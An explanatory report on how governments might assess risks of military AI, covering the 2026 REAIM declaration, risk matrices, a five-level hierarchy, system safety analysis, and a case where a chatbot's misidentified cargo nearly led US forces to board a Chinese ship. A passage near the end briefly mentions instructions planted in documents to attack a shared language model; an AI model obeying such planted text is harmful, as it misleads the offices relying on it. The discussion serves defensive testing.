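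People from companies, universities and civil society voted alongside officials, and Afina cautions against reading the results as regional positions. The Asia-Pacific meeting considered a swarm of sea vehicles, while the others considered a swarm of aircraft, so its votes on the swarm concern a somewhat different system.

Above all, people voted on safeguards, and one safeguard can address several risks. Someone might choose forensics because they fear sabotage, or because they want to know whom to blame for an accident. A safeguard may also receive few votes because it is already in place. Several participants pointed out that obeying the law is compulsory, so an official might leave legal reviews out of their top three because the ministry would carry them out anyway.

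### Who endorsed the 2026 summit declaration

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story, 85 countries attended but only 35 signed the declaration on the day. Its 20 non-binding principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. It also stresses risk assessments, testing and training.

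Support later grew to 45 states, according to the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but this was still fewer than for the two earlier texts. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports more than 50 endorsements for the 2023 Call to Action and more than 60 for the 2024 Blueprint for Action. The United States endorsed both but not the 2026 declaration.

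Europe and Canada account for 32 of the 45 endorsers, counting Türkiye and the South Caucasus as part of Europe. Four are in Africa (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three are in Latin America (Chile, Ecuador and Panama). No Gulf state endorsed the text, and the only nuclear-armed states that did were Britain, France and Pakistan.

Many states that did not endorse the 2024 text kept attending the consultations, so this list is not a reliable guide to which states take the risks seriously. Some non-endorsing states had no national AI policy to compare the text with, and a few first saw it at the summit. Others considered the initiative too Western-led or disliked its approach to risk. In 2026, tension between the United States and its European allies also made some governments hesitate, and Afina told Reuters that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

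Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the choice of whether to limit military AI as a "prisoner's dilemma". Each government might be safer if all accepted limits, but fears falling behind if its adversaries do not.

Many governments would also rather negotiate at the United Nations. RSIS calls it misleading to blame the UN talks for the divisions in A Coruña, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI. Their sponsorship shows only that those two states see the efforts as complementary. In the 2025 consultations, states with few diplomats said they would put the UN first.

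The declaration leaves out the nuclear issue that several states had stressed in Islamabad. It also omits a recommendation by an expert commission set up through REAIM for a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS considers this unsurprising, since every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. Participants in the consultations had hoped to extend the US–China statement on human control to other nuclear powers, but this now looks harder than they suggested.

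China endorsed the 2023 text but neither of its successors. These decisions are weak evidence of which risks it puts first, since a government can reject a declaration because of its wording, sponsors or forum. Chinese officials' reported fear of missing a real attack is more specific evidence. Informal contacts may also reveal more than signatures. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019, and participants in UNIDIR's round tables valued the dialogue's focus on specific sources of distrust.

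## Methods that combine testing with analysis of use

Governments that fear different risks could still agree on how to assess them. Some methods combine test results with an analysis of who is near a weapon, how its operators use it and what the law requires.

### A climate-risk framework for autonomous weapons

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science. They argue that climate change and autonomous weapons pose similar problems because in both, many factors interact and the result depends heavily on context. A flood, for example, does more damage in a crowded valley without warning sirens than in an empty one.

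An assessor starts with four determinants of risk. The table applies them to a hypothetical drone that searches for tanks near a village and attacks them by itself.

| Determinant | Meaning | Examples for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A possible source of harm | A model that may mistake tractors for tanks; a large warhead; long flights without supervision |
| Exposure | People and things within reach | Villagers, friendly troops, a power station |
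| Vulnerability | Whatever makes them easier to harm | Residents who can't leave; soldiers who have never trained with the drone |
| Response | Measures that reduce the harm | A no-attack zone around the village, a time limit, remote shutdown, outside audits |

Each example in the last column is a "driver", an individual component of a determinant. Drivers can add to the risk separately, make each other worse or set off a chain reaction. For example, a malfunction could cause several mistaken attacks in a row, and a long-range drone might carry out more of these attacks before its distant operator noticed.

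The assessor then considers risks from outside the weapon, such as political pressure to field it before testers have finished, and risks that regulation creates. A ban, for example, could lose real benefits. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* reports that Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, cited an analysis of civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. Misidentified targets accounted for about half of the casualties examined. If AI prevented half of those mistakes, which is still hypothetical, total casualties would fall by about a quarter.

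### From a risk matrix to a tolerance threshold

Blanchard and colleagues next combine severity and likelihood in a matrix. They offer this version as an illustration.

| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
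| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

These categories are too coarse for rare disasters. In the example of two faults in one system, fault A wrecks about ten small drones a year, and fault B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a war. If losing a drone counts as light harm, A's risk is "high" because the fault is almost certain to occur within a year, while B's is only "low". Yet B's expected loss is a hundred times A's. The matrix also lacks a time period. A fault with a 2 per cent chance of occurring on each mission belongs in the first column for one mission but in the last for 100 missions, because the chance that it occurs at least once is then about 87 per cent.

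Adjusting for weak evidence partly corrects this. An assessor rates the knowledge behind each estimate as strong, medium or weak, based on simulations, field trials, combat experience and how far experts agree. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a weakly supported likelihood in the first column might deserve the same rating as a strongly supported one in the second. That would raise fault B from "low" to "high". Robustness tests therefore help assessors both to estimate the likelihood and to judge how much confidence the estimate deserves.

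A rating still doesn't determine whether a weapon is acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues suggest comparing the damage to a legal or moral principle with the benefit of using the weapon, using a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

weight = (*I* × *V*₁) / (*C* × *V*₂).

Here *I* is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and *C* is how much the weapon's use matters in the particular case. *V*₁ is how much the community generally values the principle, and *V*₂ is how much it generally values the competing interest, such as national security. A high result favours protecting the principle. If *I* is 4, *C* is 2 and the community values distinction and national security equally, the result is 2. If it values national security four times as much, the result falls to 0.5. Regulators could use the results to decide whether to ban a weapon, allow it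 under conditions or accept it broadly.

Blanchard and colleagues put no actual numbers in the formula, because states have not agreed on any and the figures could look arbitrary. They want military bodies, civilians and humanitarian organisations, among others, to decide in a legitimate forum how much risk the global community should tolerate, though they admit that this community is hard to define. Two governments using the formula would at least have to reveal whether they disagreed about the weapon's effects or about the value of security.

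### A five-level hierarchy from Panwar and Shanahan

R.S. Panwar, a retired lieutenant general from the Indian Army's signals corps, developed a simpler hierarchy. It sorts systems by how likely they are to breach humanitarian law and to perform unreliably. Experts from several countries refined his model in unofficial talks. Shanahan, in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, published on the law blog Opinio Juris in 2024, describes a version with five levels. An assessor uses it as follows:

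1. Decide whether the system is a weapon or a decision-support system.
2. If it is a weapon, decide whether its risks are excessive. Level 1 is for weapons that the overwhelming majority of states think nobody should use or even develop, such as AI that replaces human judgment in launching nuclear weapons.
3. Sort the remaining weapons into high risk (level 2) and medium risk (level 3), according to their predictability, reliability, bias, lethality, autonomy and destructive power, among other things.
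4. Put decision-support systems with a direct connection to fighting in level 4, and the rest, such as personnel and finance software, in level 5.
5. Match the testing and safeguards to the level.

Tests of the model and of the whole weapon help sort systems by risk, and the risk level determines how much more testing is necessary. A fully autonomous, self-contained lethal weapon might be high risk, while an autonomous system used purely for defence would normally be medium risk. The second rule is questionable because Patriot, a defensive system, was involved in attacks on friendly forces.

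Shanahan also suggests that armed forces might tolerate more risk in level 4 than in weapons that strike targets directly. That makes sense for a planning tool whose output several people check over a week. The extra risk is harder to justify for software that nominates 1,000 targets a day, because its errors could kill more people than an error in any single missile could.

Level 1 depends on near-universal agreement, which governments rarely reach on military AI. Armed forces could still use the other four levels on their own. Shanahan presents the hierarchy as a basis for voluntary self-regulation. In Shanahan's view, a single universal framework would ignore differences between systems and their uses, and would be neither feasible nor advisable.

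### System safety analysis

System safety analysts start with the outcomes that nobody is willing to accept. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a widely used version developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they then work back to the causes:

1. They list the losses to prevent, such as the death of civilians in a mistaken attack.
2. They identify hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to those losses, such as a missile aimed at an unverified target.
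3. They map who controls what, including the software, the operators and the commanders, and what information each receives.
4. For each action, they consider what would happen if someone took it wrongly, failed to take it, took it at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late.
5. They trace the causes and set requirements that would prevent them.

Analysts identify requirements by studying how the system will be used, and testers can measure whether the design meets many of them. For example, if a commander must be able to cancel an attack within ten seconds, testers can time 200 attempts to cancel, including some with a poor radio connection.

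This method can reveal accidents in which every component works as designed. In 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of bad map information. A guidance system that hit the chosen coordinates exactly would have passed its test. An analyst working back from "bombs hit an embassy" would have had reason to ask how planners checked those coordinates.

However, the analysis does not produce a probability, and two teams may list different losses. A team that listed only dead soldiers and lost aircraft could work carefully and still never consider the embassy.

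### The false report about a Chinese ship

A near miss in spring 2026 shows what these methods could add. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Its account relies on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

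An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material on board, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, a format that military decision-makers usually treat as reliable (Ynetnews, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*). Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake.

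CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Western Journal attributes the story to the Department of War, but the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions and, according to Hindustan Times, issued no official statement. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners.

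Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate this incident and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their demand that standards ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Testing could never prove that an agency met this standard. Even if only 1 report in 1,000 contained an error, an agency issuing 50,000 reports a year would release 50 with errors.

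### Applying the five levels to the chatbot

The chatbot was not a weapon, so it would fall in level 4 or 5 of Shanahan's hierarchy. If the military had approved it for summarising documents and drafting letters, it would belong in level 5, where the risks are negligible. Once an analyst used it to produce intelligence that could lead the military to send a boarding party to a ship, it belonged in level 4, even if its developers had changed nothing.

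Level 4 requires thorough testing and an evaluation of the system's limitations. Either might have shown that the chatbot assessed cargo poorly. In the Daily Caller News Foundation interview published by The Western Journal, Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project said the chatbot was not designed for targeting and probably shouldn't have been used this way.

But the military could apply the right level only if someone knew about the new use. A written rule would depend on a busy analyst remembering it. Engineers could instead stop the office version of the chatbot from searching intercepts or producing documents in the standard intelligence format. Anyone who needed those functions would have to use a version tested for level 4.

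### Working back from an unwanted boarding

A system safety analyst would begin with the loss, such as a deadly clash between American and Chinese forces over harmless cargo. The main hazard is that commanders send armed personnel to a ship based on an unverified claim. The table lists requirements that might follow from the reported events.

| Stage | What reportedly happened | Possible requirement | How to test it |
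|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the cargo | The chatbot misidentified the material | The software quotes the manifest entry behind each claim | Compare 1,000 answers with the manifests |
| Writing the report | AI put the findings into a standard format | The report marks AI-generated claims and includes their sources | Inspect a random sample of reports |
| Preparing the operation | Aircraft took off before officials examined the evidence closely | A second analyst checks the original intelligence before forces move | Insert false reports into exercises |

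The exercises would measure the human part of the process, which a test of the chatbot alone would not. If staff caught 36 of 40 false reports, their estimated miss rate would be 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 24 per cent. This estimate is imprecise, but much better than assuming that a second reader catches everything.

An extra check also delays action, which matters if the next report is true. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers 30 nautical miles in two hours. A two-hour check would do little harm if the ship were a day from port, but it could let a real shipment escape if the ship were about to dock. The analyst could therefore allow aircraft to take off during the check and forbid only the boarding.

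The officials who examined the report at the last moment prevented the loss. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether a rule required them to examine it or someone happened to be suspicious. A system safety analyst would need to know, because a check is more likely to happen again if a rule requires it.

### What narrower reviews could have caught

A robustness tester could have given the chatbot manifests for ships with known cargoes, then changed the wording, removed entries or mixed in unreliable web pages. This would have shown how often it mistook ordinary industrial goods for nuclear components. Even with a low error rate, most of its alarms would be false, as with warnings of nuclear attack. If 1 ship in 10,000 carried nuclear components and the chatbot wrongly flagged 1 harmless ship in 200, it would produce about 50 false alarms for every real shipment. The tester would also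 have had to think in advance of testing the chatbot on cargo manifests.

A security reviewer would have looked for an attacker, and no report mentions one, but the reviewer might still have prevented the incident by restricting the data. Most accounts say the chatbot combined the public and secret material, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed it the classified intercepts. If the analyst typed secrets into a commercial chatbot on the public internet, a reviewer would have had good reason to block that use. But an approved government chatbot on a classified network could have passed the review and given the same wrong answer.

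An analysis of use would probably have caught the weakness in the process. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government used different tools and had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several sources also thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. An assessor who interviewed analysts beforehand could have learned of both problems. The Indian Express reports a source's claim that similar false answers had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. But interviews would not have shown how often the chatbot misread a manifest, and the assessor would still have needed that error rate from the robustness tester to decide how many second readers to hire.

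Choosing the right interviews and test questions is much easier after the incident than before it. An assessor in 2025 would have faced hundreds of possible uses of the same chatbot and no sign that cargo manifests deserved special attention.

### The argument for naming the exact system

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood and colleagues trace much of the confusion about military AI to the term itself. People sometimes use it for one specific type of system and sometimes for almost anything automated, often without saying which they mean. Wood and colleagues therefore want people to name the exact system.

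Their examples of intelligence software need different tests. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, claims to have collected 10 billion images of faces and has offered its services to Ukraine. The main technical risk of its software is a false match. If the software wrongly matched a photograph with one stored image in a million, a search of all 10 billion would return about 10,000 false matches. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and lets users ask questions in ordinary language. An assessor would need to check how an error in one source affects the combined picture, and a test for false face matches would reveal little about that.

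Wood and colleagues borrow Paul Scharre's comparison of AI to other general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. Officials assess a particular radar or electric fence, rather than whether electricity is acceptable in war. By the same reasoning, they should decide whether a particular targeting tool is acceptable, and a general verdict on "military AI" would not help them.

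General-purpose models are the main difficulty for this argument, because the same software can plan a training course, summarise intercepts and write an intelligence report. "Chatbot" is a much more precise term than "AI", but using it would not have helped anyone foresee the incident with the Chinese ship. The Pentagon says that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If they entered 30 million, and one prompt in 10 million put a false claim into a report that could lead to military action, there would have been three such reports. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* points out that it isn't known whether the analyst used GenAI.mil.

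A defender of precise names could reply that officials should also name the use, for example "a language model that identifies cargo from ship manifests". This fits Wood and colleagues' emphasis on context. It works for planned uses, but users of a general-purpose model keep inventing new ones.

Armed forces could also buy more specialised software. Tyler Saltsman, who runs EdgeRunner AI, recommends small models trained for particular military missions, which is what his company sells. A narrower model would give users fewer opportunities to use it for untested tasks. It would not necessarily be safer at its own task, since specialised targeting software still depends on a database that may be out of date.

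Assessors would also waste effort if they treated each use of a shared model as an unrelated system. If 50 offices use the same language model, a newly discovered way of planting instructions in documents could affect all 50. One team could test the model for that weakness once and send the result to every office. Each office would then have to determine what a successful attack could do to its own work.

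### What broad and narrow assessments cost

Broad assessments require expertise that is hard to assemble. A full study of the ship incident would need people who understand language models, intelligence reporting, the law on boarding foreign ships and Chinese naval behaviour, all with security clearance. Engineers can run a robustness test on their own, but they may not know which mistakes matter. Confusing two types of industrial pump is trivial in a spare-parts catalogue but could be disastrous in a search for nuclear equipment.

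Secrecy hampers broad assessments more than narrow ones. A broad assessment has to combine the model's test results with war plans, rules of engagement and intelligence about the enemy, and few officials are allowed to see all of these. A narrow assessment needs only the software and suitable data, and testers can sometimes replace secret images with public ones of similar vehicles. But secrecy may also prevent testers from learning where the software's output goes, so nobody warns the people who rely on it about its errors.

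The two approaches also take time at different stages. Interviews, exercises and legal reviews can last months, during which the supplier may replace the model. Engineers can rerun an automated test in a few hours after every update. However, a force that skips the longer analysis may lose the time it saved if it discovers after deployment that operators can't recognise the software's mistakes, because it may then have to redesign the display and retrain thousands of people.

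Broad assessments also rely more on judgment. No experiment can measure how often a mistaken boarding would lead to a battle with China, so one expert might estimate a chance of 1 in 10 and another 1 in 1,000. Narrow assessments replace much of this guesswork with measurements. Someone still has to judge which conditions to test, but a reader who sees only the final accuracy figure may not realise this.

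Results from broad assessments are difficult to compare. Blanchard and colleagues warn that subjective scores could lead different regulators to different conclusions about similar weapons, or one regulator to different conclusions in different years. In their illustrative matrix, an official who put the chance of serious harm at 19 per cent would rate the risk "negligible", and a colleague who put it at 21 per cent would rate it "high". They mention continuous scales with bands of uncertainty as a possible improvement. Narrow results are easy to compare when two models perform the same task on the same data. They are little help in deciding whether to repair a vehicle detector that is right 80 per cent of the time or a chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time, because the chatbot's rarer mistakes may be far more harmful.

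A ministry could save time by testing every system narrowly and reserving broad assessments for the most dangerous uses. If a narrow test took one team a week and a broad assessment took another six weeks, 12 teams could test all 378 of the Pentagon's reported use cases and broadly assess 40 of them in about a year.

This plan depends on choosing the right 40 systems. Officials who sorted systems by their stated purpose would probably have left out a general chatbot, because most of its users do ordinary office work. They would have been more likely to include it if they had asked which secret data it could search and who might act on its answers.
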